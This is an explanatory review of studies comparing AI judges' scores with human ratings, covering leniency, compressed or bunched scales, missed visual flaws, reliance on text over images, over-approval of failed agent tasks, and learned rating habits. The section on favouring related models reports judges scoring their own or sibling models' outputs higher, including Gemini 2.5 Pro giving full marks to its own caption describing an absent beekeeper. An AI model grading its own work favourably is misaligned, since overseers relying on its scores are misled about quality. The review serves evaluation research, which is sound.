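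For work done with OpenAI's models, the judge's average score was 3.85 and people's was 3.52, a gap of +0.33. For work done with Anthropic's Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40, a gap of +0.15 when calculated from unrounded averages. The two gaps do not differ significantly (p = 0.07), so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 favoured OpenAI's models. The judge was lenient in both cases, even though its average scores were well below 5.

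The raters agreed poorly with each other, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.39 depending on the task. Random disagreement should have little effect on the gap, because it largely averages out over 162 submissions. Strict raters would widen the gap however many submissions they scored, and these raters were only five members of the researchers' own laboratory, with three assigned to each task. A group that small could easily be 0.1 points stricter than typical raters, which could account for much of the +0.15 gap but is a less convincing explanation of the +0.33 gap. Only one of the three tasks involved images, and the gaps combine all three, so they aren't direct evidence about how GPT-5 grades pictures.

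*MC-SEARCH* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps on a benchmark of questions that require several searches through text and images. One question shows a painting of an angel and asks, among other things, which museum owns it and what the museum paid for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each system's answer and reasoning with a reference text and gave scores from 0 to 5. Computer science PhD experts then scored 100 of the answers.

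The published differences are +0.08 for accuracy, +0.12 for coverage of the key names and facts, −0.02 for coherence and +0.275 for alignment, which is roughly whether the answer keeps to the evidence and the expected steps. Ning and colleagues don't specify the order of subtraction. If they subtracted people's scores from the judge's, as is usual, the differences indicate leniency. If they did the reverse, the judge was slightly severe. The judge's instructions contain no images, so this is a test of comparing texts.

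Ning and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Qwen-VL-Plus rescore samples of the answers. The average scores of any two judges differed by less than 0.04 points, so all three judges probably shared any gap with human raters, and averaging their scores would not have removed it. Judges' averages aren't always this close. In Li and colleagues' study of app screens, they differed by more than a point for one generator. A reference answer may have helped keep the judges' scores close in Ning and colleagues' study.

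The largest gaps by far come from grading search results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models graded how well passages answered search queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). On two standard collections with human labels, the models scored passages 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than people did, on average. They overrated 45% to 67% of the passages and underrated only 5% to 12%. When the models could only choose between relevant and not relevant, the gap ranged from 8% to 43% of the scale.

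Most of the overrating was mild. The models tended to avoid scores of 0, so they often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. Part of the gap may come from the scale itself. When people have given a passage a 0, the judge can only match that score or exceed it, so a collection with many irrelevant passages will produce a positive gap even if the judge's errors are random.

The same models did better when they compared two passages of different quality. Yu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. But the models changed their answer with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties.

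In *Video-Bench*, GPT-4o scored higher than people on eight of the nine criteria. The paper reports an average absolute difference of 0.18 points across all nine. A difference of that size would be 9% of the available range on the four criteria that use a 1-to-3 scale and 4.5% on the five that use a 1-to-5 scale.

### The gaps on a common scale

A gap of 0.3 points is a larger share of a 0-to-3 scale than of a 0-to-5 scale. To make the studies easier to compare, the last column below gives each gap as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. On a 1-to-5 scale, that distance is 4 points, so 10% equals 0.4 points.

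| Study | Judge | Criterion or material | Signed gap | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt relevance | −0.07 | −7% |
| | | Content coherence | −0.05 | −5% |
| | | Aesthetic quality | −0.01 | −1% |
| | | Artifacts | +0.06 | +6% |
| Shih and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Answers by Qwen 2.5 | −0.20 | −4% |
| | | Answers by Phi-4 | −0.10 | −2% |
| | | Answers by Gemini 2.5 | +0.27 | +5% |
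| Morabito and colleagues | GPT-5 | Work done with Claude models | +0.15 | +4% |
| | | Work done with OpenAI models | +0.33 | +8% |
| Ning and colleagues (if judge minus people) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Coherence | −0.02 | 0% |
| | | Accuracy | +0.08 | +2% |
| | | Coverage of key facts | +0.12 | +2% |
| | | Alignment | +0.275 | +6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Four small open models | Relevance of text passages | +0.46 to +0.90 | +15% to +30% |

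Apart from the small search models, every gap in the table is within 8% of the range, or about a third of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Larger gaps occur elsewhere, as in *EnterpriseClawBench*, where the judge of office files scored visual files 17% of the range lower than people did, on a sample of 24. If a judge averages 3.9 where people average 3.5, the gap is 10% of the range, slightly larger than any multimodal judge's gap in the table.

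The comparison is rough because the studies used different items, rubrics and panels. It also mixes gaps for single criteria or systems with gaps for whole studies, which tend to be smaller because opposite errors can cancel.

### How much of the claim holds

Judges often give scores near the top of the scale, but people also give high scores when the items are good, as with GPT-Image-1. Judges give higher scores than people on artifacts in *ImagenWorld*, on most of the video criteria, in the chatbot tasks graded by GPT-5, and on search results graded by small models. They give lower scores than people on prompt relevance, coherence and edits in *ImagenWorld*, and on the visual office files.

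Multimodal judges are not lenient in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored the same images higher than people did on one criterion and lower on another.

Whether a judge scores higher or lower than people depends on the judge and the material as well as the criterion. The *ImagenWorld* results fit the idea that judges are lenient about visible flaws and severe about whether an image follows its instructions, but the *Video-Bench* results don't. Five of the nine criteria in *Video-Bench* concern whether the video matches its prompt, and GPT-4o scored higher than people on at least four of those five. Someone who has measured leniency in one judge therefore can't assume that another judge will be lenient on the same criterion.

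## Compression of the scale, and how it differs from leniency

A judge that avoids both ends of the scale overrates bad images and underrates good ones. The average gap between its scores and human ratings then depends largely on which images it grades, so the same judge can be lenient on one set and severe on another without changing how it scores.

### The slope

Suppose we plot the judge's score for each image against the panel's and fit a straight line through the points. The slope of that line is how much the judge's score rises, on average, when the panel's rises by one point:

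slope = Σ(J − J̄)(P − P̄) / Σ(P − P̄)².

A judge that adds 0.4 to every panel score has a slope of 1, while a slope below 1 indicates compression. For example, a hypothetical judge might always give a score of 1.5 + 0.5 × P, where P is the panel's score. It gives a 2 where the panel gives a 1 and a 4 where the panel gives a 5, and it agrees with the panel only at 3. Here is how it scores two sets of five images.

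| | Panel's scores | Panel's average | Judge's average | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak set | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Strong set | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

A team that tested the judge on the weak set would call it lenient, and a team that used the strong set would call it severe. For any judge that follows a straight line like this,

signed gap = (1 − slope) × (crossing point − panel's average),

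where the crossing point is the score at which judge and panel agree, in this case 3. Subtracting 0.6 from all the judge's scores would correct its average on the weak set but leave it 1.2 points too low on the strong one. The judge also understates progress. Between the two sets, the panel's average rises by 2.4 points and the judge's by only 1.2.

The slope equals r × σJ / σP, so it can fall below 1 either because the judge's scores are less spread out than the panel's or because the correlation is weak. Judge B in the ten-image example has a slope of 0.60 because it never gives a 1 or a 5. Judge C's slope is 0.70, even though it uses every score as often as the panel does. Checking whether a judge avoids the ends of the scale therefore requires the ratio of the spreads, σJ / σP, as well as the slope.

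That ratio can vary by task, even for a single judge. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports ratios of 0.58 for humour ratings and 1.10 for relevance ratings from Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers rather than text. Even at 1.10, the slope is below 1 unless the judge's correlation with people exceeds 0.91.

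Some judges may stretch the scale instead. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred code tidied by an AI model over the raw version in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the gap between the human's. With only one human rater, there is no way to tell whose scores were off.

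### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of compression in multimodal judges, uses a clock-drawing test for cognitive impairment. A person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans, with 100 for each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 available zeros. Few benchmarks have this many items at the ends of the scale. The models rated clocks that people drew by hand, so the study does not test how they grade AI-generated content.

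GPT-5 received each drawing with the rubric and had to answer with only a number. Its mean absolute error was 0.67, and 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score. For comparison, the researchers trained several vision models on other drawings from the same survey. The best of these had a lower error, 0.52, but slightly fewer of its scores (91%) were within one point. The worst did less well than GPT-5, with an error of 1.46.

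GPT-5 scored too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top, though its overall figures look good. It raised 57 of the 97 zeros to a 1 and scored only 34 correctly. Of the 100 fives, it lowered 60 to a 4 and gave a 5 to just 22. These counts imply that it averaged at least 0.7 points too high on the zeros and at least 0.96 too low on the fives. Within-one agreement counts most of these errors as agreement because they are only one point off.

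Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model systematically avoids extreme scores. The evidence is stronger at the bottom of the scale than at the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the zeros but to only 2 of the 100 ones, so it partly distinguished the two groups but gave the lowest score too rarely. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 of the fours and 22 of the fives, so it seems not to have distinguished those drawings when awarding 5s, and stretching its scores would not fix that. The researchers take this result as a sign that the model can award a 5 but withholds it, but a judge that merely gave too few 5s would still give more of them to the fives than to the fours.

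The overall statistics are also less decisive than they appear. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the best trained model's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 made errors toward the middle of the scale on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model, but it also made more errors overall. Based on the published figures, GPT-5 was wrong on roughly 57% of the drawings and the trained model on about 42%, so about six in ten of each model's errors were toward the middle.

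GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet had larger errors than GPT-5, ranging from 0.75 to 0.87. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings labeled 5. The researchers also tested GPT-5 on 386 drawings from a Thai clinical population, and it again raised low scores and lowered high ones. Both sets of drawings were scored with the same six-level rubric, so this replication doesn't show whether the pattern holds on other kinds of scale.

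Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the prompt was to blame:

| Prompt given to GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Zeros scored 0 | Fives scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric and 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Medical wording removed | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The 30 examples, five for each score, brought GPT-5's average error close to the best trained model's. They helped mainly at the top of the scale. Most of the items that should have scored zero still scored too high, and the examples corrected only about six more of them.

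Removing the medical wording was meant to test whether the model becomes cautious when a score sounds like a diagnosis. Its scores got worse, which counts against that idea. However, the rewritten prompt also specified that the clock should show 11:10, which the original prompt had not mentioned. This alone might have led the model to check the hands more closely and give fewer 5s. The share of zeros scored correctly barely changed, so the model mainly became harsher on good drawings. The test can't separate the effect of removing the medical words from that of adding the time.

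The researchers argue that errors at the extremes matter most for screening. But their cutoff treats a score of 3 or less as impaired, so a 0 raised to 1 still counts as impaired and a 5 lowered to 4 still counts as healthy. Such errors would matter more to a doctor tracking a patient's decline from year to year, or to a laboratory that keeps only images scored 5. Gemini's errors on good drawings did affect screening, because it classed 72% of the fours and fives as impaired.

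### Bunching at the top

Other judges avoid only the lower part of the scale. A judge whose score is always 2.5 + 0.5 × P has the same slope as the first invented judge, but its crossing point is 5. It gives the worst images a 3 and the best a 5, so it is lenient on both sets from the first table, by 1.6 points on the weak set and 0.4 on the strong set. If it has to answer in whole numbers, it can give only 3, 4 or 5, and will often give the same score to images of different quality.

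Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often judges give tied scores to text answers. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and had 12 judges score the answers one at a time. On a 1-to-5 scale, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, the same score in 42.5%, and a lower score in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied most often, in 69% of pairs.

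The Llama judge gives tied scores to more than two pairs in five, so a laboratory using it to pick the better answer would have to choose at random for those pairs. Multiplying or shifting the scores afterwards can't break a tie, which makes bunching harder to repair than compression in a judge that gives decimals. With a 1-to-10 scale, the same judge's ties fell to 27.1% of pairs, while its reversals rose to 11.7%. The finer scale thus let it make more distinctions, most of them correct. Girrbach and colleagues also tried deriving finer scores from the judges' internal probabilities.

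These figures show that the judge's scores are too coarse to separate many pairs. They don't show that the judge is lenient compared with people, because the preferences came from GPT-4 and both answers in a pair may have been good. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) includes a check for that possibility. Its judges gave bunched scores to reference translations and summaries, which are supposed to be good. When some of these judges scored the output of real systems, all of them gave lower scores on average, with a wider spread, so they were able to use more of the scale.

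When human scores also cluster in a narrow range, a judge that compresses the scale can look more accurate than one that better separates good replies from bad. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human ratings of chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset. A constant guess, which has a slope of 0 because it ignores the reply, exactly matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while three language-model judges that read the replies did so between 39% and 55% of the time.

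### How much of the slope comes from noise in the human ratings

Even a perfect judge, which always returns the common part of the panel's scores, would have a slope below 1. Its slope equals the panel's reliability, R, because the rest of the variation in the panel's scores is noise that the judge's scores don't track. With three raters, R is 0.75 if the reliability of a single rating is 0.50, and only 0.56 if it is 0.30. This is an example of regression to the mean. The images with the lowest panel scores include some that were scored too low by chance, and a judge that scores those images correctly will score them higher than the panel did. Likewise, it will score some of the highest-scored images lower than the panel did.

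Random errors in the judge's scores don't have this effect, as long as they are independent of the panel's errors and the scores stay clear of the ends of the scale. A judge's slope should therefore be compared with R rather than 1. If the panel's reliability is 0.75, its errors explain most of why a slope of 0.70 falls below 1. If the reliability is 0.98, the same slope indicates real compression or a judge that does not fully track quality. The clock study compared each judge with one reference score per drawing, and mistakes in those scores would make any judge's scores look somewhat compressed, including those of the trained models. The small difference between the slopes is therefore better evidence than GPT-5's slope alone.

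In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Eleven of the 12 were severe on average, so reporting only average severity would have hidden the high scores for the weakest essays. Sunkavalli treats both gaps as inflated by regression to the mean, because the essays were sorted by the same human scores the judges were compared with. The paper shows how to remove this inflation when at least two people have rated every item.

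For a fairer test, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English school essays, each scored by two trained raters. The study sorted the essays by the first rater's score and subtracted the second rater's score from the judge's. If the first rater happened to be harsh on an essay, the second had no reason to be harsh too, so chance errors no longer create a slope in this difference. A slope of zero means no compression, and a negative slope means that the judge's leniency falls as quality rises.

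Compression persisted on two of the four sets of essays. All 11 judges in this part of the study had negative slopes on both sets, while the comparison between the two human raters had a positive slope. On a third set there was no compression, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the pattern reversed. Some judges therefore compress the scale more than noise can explain, but they may not do so on different material. Researchers could run the same check on images by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judge's scores with those of the other raters.

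A slope that passes this check can still reflect the judge's uncertainty rather than a tendency to avoid extreme scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5. Without the answer key, they gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. If a correct answer deserves a 5 and an incorrect one a 1, the slope rose from 0.40 to 0.83. When a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, a score near the middle is reasonable, and telling the judge to use the full scale would not supply the missing knowledge.

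### What the ends of the scale do to scores

A 1-to-5 scale can also make a lenient judge look compressed. Judge A in the ten-image example scores every image one point too high, except that it can't go above 5. Its gap is therefore +1 for images that people scored from 1 to 4 and zero for those they scored 5, which lowers its slope to 0.80. If people had scored every image 5, the gap would be zero throughout and the scores wouldn't show any leniency.

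Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose a judge gives the right score half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time, but any score outside the scale is recorded as a 1 or a 5. It averages 3 on images that should get a 3. On images that should get a 5, it averages 4.75, because its high errors are recorded as 5s. For the same reason, it averages 1.25 on images that should get a 1. With equal numbers of images at each score, its slope is 0.9, even though it has no built-in bias toward the middle.

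The limits of the scale can't explain all of GPT-5's behaviour on the clock drawings. If its errors were equally likely to be high or low, it should have matched at least half of the human 0s and at least half of the human 5s, because it couldn't score below 0 or above 5. It matched 35% of the 0s and 22% of the 5s. With the scored examples, these shares rose to 41% and 52%, so the limits of the scale could account for the result on the 5s but not on the 0s. Mistakes in the human scores might explain some of the remaining shortfall.

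A judge that rarely uses one end of the scale can change a study's conclusions without changing its rankings. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, and compares test conversations with control conversations. Its two AI judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But the second judge rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the first. This left less room for a difference between the test and control conversations. In one group of 24 comparisons, the first judge's scores produced 22 significant results and one effect in the opposite direction, while the second's produced 12 and eight.

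The ends of the scale limit people's ratings too. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey experiment on attitudes to policy risks, notes that someone who picks a 5 may hold a stronger view than the scale can express. It uses a Tobit model, which treats a top score as "5 or more" and a bottom score as "1 or less" and estimates the effect on the underlying opinion. In the study where more participants reached the maximum, the Tobit estimates were larger than those from ordinary regression. Likewise, when most of a generator's images earn a 5, neither the panel's average nor the judge's can reflect the full advantage of a better generator.

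Such effects can be tested by repeating the analysis on items away from the ends of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this in a study of how an earlier score affects a judge's own rating. Judges' scores tended to drop, and a ceiling could have contributed, because a judge already near 5 has more room to move down than up. In the simplest analysis, the drops were larger near the ceiling. But 50 of the 60 combinations of model and task away from the ceiling also showed a drop, and the average change was −0.23 points, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the drops.

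## Why a judge gives high scores: the proposed causes and their tests

A judge may give a flawed image a high score because it doesn't detect the flaw, or it may detect the flaw and pass the image anyway. Researchers have suggested that judges give more weight to a well-written answer than to the picture, seldom reject anything, favour the work of related models, or have learnt to score like lenient human raters. These explanations predict leniency in different cases, so experiments can partly separate them. But most of the experiments measure the proposed cause, not the difference between the judge's scores and those of human raters.

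### Missed flaws

If judges are lenient because they overlook flaws, their scores should be well above human scores for flawed images and close to them for flawless ones. The gap should also be largest on criteria that depend on visual detail, which would fit the positive gap on artifacts in *ImagenWorld*.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested judges on planted errors. Their benchmark, Focus, started with good written answers to 600 questions about images and good generated images for 750 prompts. Gemini models then made altered copies, for example with a shop sign that reads "COEFEE" or a shadow that points toward the light. Human annotators compared the copies with the originals and separated errors that deserved a lower score from harmless changes. The benchmark contains more than 4,000 altered outputs. Four judges scored the originals and the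 copies one at a time. Here is how often a judge without a rubric gave an altered image the same score as the original.

| Judge | Same score after a harmful edit | Same score after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 68% |

The first column suggests that the judges missed about half of the errors, but the true share may be higher. The study counts any change in score as a detection, even a rise. The judges also changed their scores after 32% to 45% of the harmless edits. A harmful edit changed the score only about 9 to 14 percentage points more often than a harmless one.

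Some of these flaws are hard to find without the original for comparison. The annotators had both versions, but a rater who saw only the altered image might also miss the shadow. A missed flaw makes a judge lenient only if the panel notices it, so these percentages can't be converted into a signed gap between the judge's scores and the panel's.

The judges did better when they saw both versions and had to choose. With the simplest prompt, they failed to pick the original in 32% to 36% of image pairs. So they could detect some of the flaws that had not affected their scores, although finding a difference between two images is easier than finding a fault in one.

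Khan and colleagues also checked whether judges noticed errors without deducting points for them. A second model read the Gemini judge's explanations. Some mentioned an error that had left the score unchanged, but counting these as detections improved the results only marginally. Most of the errors the judge failed to penalise were also missing from its explanations, as one would expect if it hadn't noticed them. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When the judges scored generated images with a detailed rubric, they did best at a medium reasoning setting and worse at the highest one.

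### Reading instead of looking

Many multimodal judges grade written answers about a picture, and they may rely more on the answer's text than on the picture. A judge that does this would score detailed wrong answers too high and short correct ones too low.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested whether 26 models use the picture at all. Each model scored answers from 1 to 10, then scored the same answers again after the researchers had removed or replaced the question or the image. The researchers expressed each drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 50%. These are the average drops:

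| Change | All judges | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Unrelated image | 52% | 96% | 96% | 30% |
| Black image | 29% | 91% | 68% | 19% |

Nearly all the judges gave very low scores when the answer didn't fit the question, but many still gave high scores when it didn't fit the image. When GPT-5.1 received neither the question nor the image, its scores fell by only 20% of the possible drop, so an answer that had earned a 9 would still get about 7.4. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 responded strongly to an unrelated image, so only some models overlook the mismatch.

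An answer about a black rectangle may have no right score, so Lee and colleagues let three of the judges reply "N/A". The judges did so in 7% to 26% of cases, and their overall results on the remaining cases were slightly worse than before. The problem hardly applies to the unrelated images, because an answer that describes a different picture is plainly wrong.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines what judges rely on instead of the image. In one example, the question is what a park is called. The first answer is that the name isn't visible, which is correct, and the second is a name supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, even though the same model, when given the question directly, answers that the name can't be determined.

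The researchers used pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. GPT-4o labelled which answer in each pair was more informative, without access to the image. When people had preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85% of the time. When they had preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26% of the time. This difference of 59 percentage points was 45 in pairs of similar length, so a preference for long answers explains only part of it. GPT-4o's result may be exaggerated because the same model labelled the pairs and judged them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a difference, of 41 points.

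Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%. The drop was small partly because of the test itself. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose that answer would have beaten GPT-4o without looking at the images.

A further experiment suggests that the judge could extract more from the images than it had been using, so poor vision wasn't the only problem. The judge first corrected both answers against the image and merged them into one text, then compared the original answers with that text. On pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26% to 45%.

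These results come from choices between two answers, so they don't show how many points a detailed wrong answer gains on a 1-to-5 scale. They also don't apply directly to generated images, where the judge has no written answer to follow.

A judge that keeps its verdict after an image is changed may have looked at the image but missed the change. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited images so that a false statement about them became true, then checked whether nine judges changed their verdicts. On a set of 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision changed its verdict no more often after these edits than after a harmless re-encoding of the image. Yet with the unedited images, it always scored correct reasoning above a version with a false visual detail. It could read those images, so it probably missed the edits. A judge could also miss the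 planted errors in Focus, but it is unlikely to miss a black or unrelated image.

### Reluctance to reject

A judge may also be too ready to approve whatever it receives. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. People had marked the feedback from six of the AI systems as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The study involved only text and code.

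These two rates determine how lenient a pass-or-fail judge will be on a given set of outputs. Let b be the share of outputs that are bad according to people, F the share of bad outputs that the judge passes, and M the share of good outputs that it fails. People pass 1 − b of the outputs. The judge passes

(1 − b)(1 − M) + bF,

and subtracting the people's pass rate leaves

gap = bF − (1 − b)M.

The judge's pass rate is higher than people's when it passes more bad outputs than it fails good ones. Suppose that 70% of the outputs are good and people pass exactly those, while the judge passes 96% of the good outputs and 75% of the bad ones. The gap is then 0.30 × 0.75 − 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.225 − 0.028, or about +0.20, so the judge passes about 90% of the outputs.

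The same judge becomes less lenient as the outputs improve:

| Bad outputs | People pass | Judge passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 85.5% | +0.355 |
| 30% | 70% | 89.7% | +0.197 |
| 10% | 90% | 93.9% | +0.039 |
| 5% | 95% | 95.0% | 0.000 |
| 2% | 98% | 95.6% | −0.024 |

When fewer than about 5% of outputs are bad, the judge is slightly too harsh. As with a compressed scale, no fixed correction works for both weak and strong generators, and most of the improvement doesn't show in the judge's pass rate. Between the first row and the third, the share of good outputs rises by 40 percentage points, but the pass rate rises by only 8.

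Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this fault. In the data Jain and colleagues collected, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with the rates above would be right about 91% of the time on such data, while one that marked all feedback as valid would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Not every judge in the study was reluctant to reject feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the formula, its pass rate would be 11 or 12 percentage points too low on data with 7.5% bad outputs. The largest error by any single judge on the six systems was also too severe. That judge estimated that 75% of one system's feedback was valid, while people judged 93% of it valid.

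A low rejection rate doesn't explain why a judge accepts invalid feedback. A model that can't find the bug in a program will also accept bad advice about it. All 14 judges missed about a quarter of the invalid feedback, so some of it may have been hard to recognise.

Better evidence of a tendency to approve comes from multimodal judges. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models check whether AI agents had completed tasks such as adding the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The judges received a record of the agent's actions, including screenshots. The study compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own scripts, with some corrections, rather than with human ratings. Some judges detected only 50% of the failures, and the tendency to approve persisted across more than 28 prompt designs.

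In the two-step method, the judge describes what success should look like before it sees what the agent did. This raised the failure detection rate by up to 25 percentage points. The models' vision was the same with or without this step, so they must have been approving some failures they could recognise.

### Favouring related models

If judges favour models from their own family, the gap between judge and human scores should be larger for those models than for others. A higher score from the judge alone doesn't prove favouritism, because those models' outputs may be better.

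Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, try to separate preference from quality with a method called Philautia-Eval. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 photographs and then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. That produced 1.3 million scores. The averages form a table with a column for each judge and a row for each caption writer, which the researchers adjust in two steps:

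1. In each column, they subtract the judge's average and divide by the spread of its scores. This removes differences in strictness and in how much of the scale the judges use.
2. In each row, they do the same with the adjusted scores. This removes the quality of the writer's captions, as the 12 judges together saw it.

The remainder is how much more a judge favours a given model's captions than the other judges do. All 12 models favoured their own captions, with and without the references. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption mentioning a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph, while most other judges scored that caption below their average.

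These values are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many points a model gains by judging itself. With 12 judges, no value can exceed √11, or 3.32, no matter how far apart the judges' scores are. InternVL's 3.02 is close to that limit, which means that almost no other judge scored InternVL's captions as high as InternVL did.

Some models also favoured related models. LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two successors that inherited parts of its training pipeline. Among four models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 ratings they gave one another were above the norm. Koyama and colleagues can't tell whether shared training data or shared design caused this.

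This method can't explain why a judge's scores are high overall, because the first step removes each judge's average. It also uses the 12 judges' combined opinion as the measure of quality, so it would miss any preference that all the judges share but people don't. Another limit is that the captions are text, and favouritism toward generated images may work differently. In *ImagenWorld*, the Gemini judge scored edits made by another Gemini model most severely.

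### Habits learnt from people

Managers rarely give their staff the lowest ratings, and language models may have learned the same leniency from text written by people. If so, models should be lenient in the same situations as managers, especially when there is no clear standard of performance.

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives. In one version, the instructions assigned each score to a fifth of these executives, from 1 for the worst 20% to 5 for the best 20%. The correct average is therefore 3, so measuring leniency requires no human panel. The model's average was 3.57, and it gave a 1 to 0.2% of the executives instead of 20%.

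The leniency disappeared when the model had an objective standard. It rated workers who had typed out text from images, using each worker's result on one page and the average and spread of all workers' results. With the same five bands, its ratings were neither lenient nor clustered in the middle. In another comparison, on a scale from 0 to 100, people rated workers about 10 points higher when they knew the rating would determine a bonus, but the bonus made no difference to the model's ratings.

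Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model's leniency comes from its training texts, which tend to describe leaders positively and avoid harsh judgments. They didn't test this explanation, and their results fit it only in part, because a model that simply imitated human raters would also have been more generous when a bonus was at stake. A lack of information about the executives could explain ratings close to 3, but not an average well above it. The study involved no images, so it's unclear whether the same leniency affects scores for pictures.

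Another possible cause is preference training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model toward the answers people like best. If people like tactful answers, this stage may teach a model to avoid low scores, or to avoid extreme scores at both ends of the scale. Andrade and colleagues suggest that preference training and limitations of the initial training on text could each contribute to over-approval, but they test neither.

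The obvious test is to compare a model before and after this later training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) did this with text. One small model gave only 0s and 10s before the training, and afterwards it gave 95% of the stories the same score. The study concludes that models of this size can't follow instructions to score by a rubric before the training, so their 0s and 10s aren't real judgments. Because the training gave the model the ability to judge, the comparison can't show whether it also changed the model's strictness or taught it to avoid extreme scores.

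There is slightly more evidence about self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted reference judgments from the scores models gave their own answers. It found some self-preference in models both with and without preference training, so that training can't be the only source of the bias.

The claim that preference training makes judges lenient, or makes them avoid extreme scores, remains untested because none of these studies trained copies of one model on different preference data and then compared the copies' signed gaps on the same images.

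### What better vision would change

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimated how many errors come from poor vision. They gave judges a correct answer about an image and a copy of that answer with a false visual detail, and also asked them a direct question about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to score the correct answer higher in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the question correctly but still didn't penalise the false detail. For Flex-Judge, a second small model, these two kinds of error occurred in 9.4% and 14.1% of cases.

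By this estimate, perfect vision would remove at most 46% of the first judge's errors and 40% of the second's. The true limits could be somewhat higher, because a vision error is mistaken for a judgment error when the judge guesses the answer to the direct question correctly.

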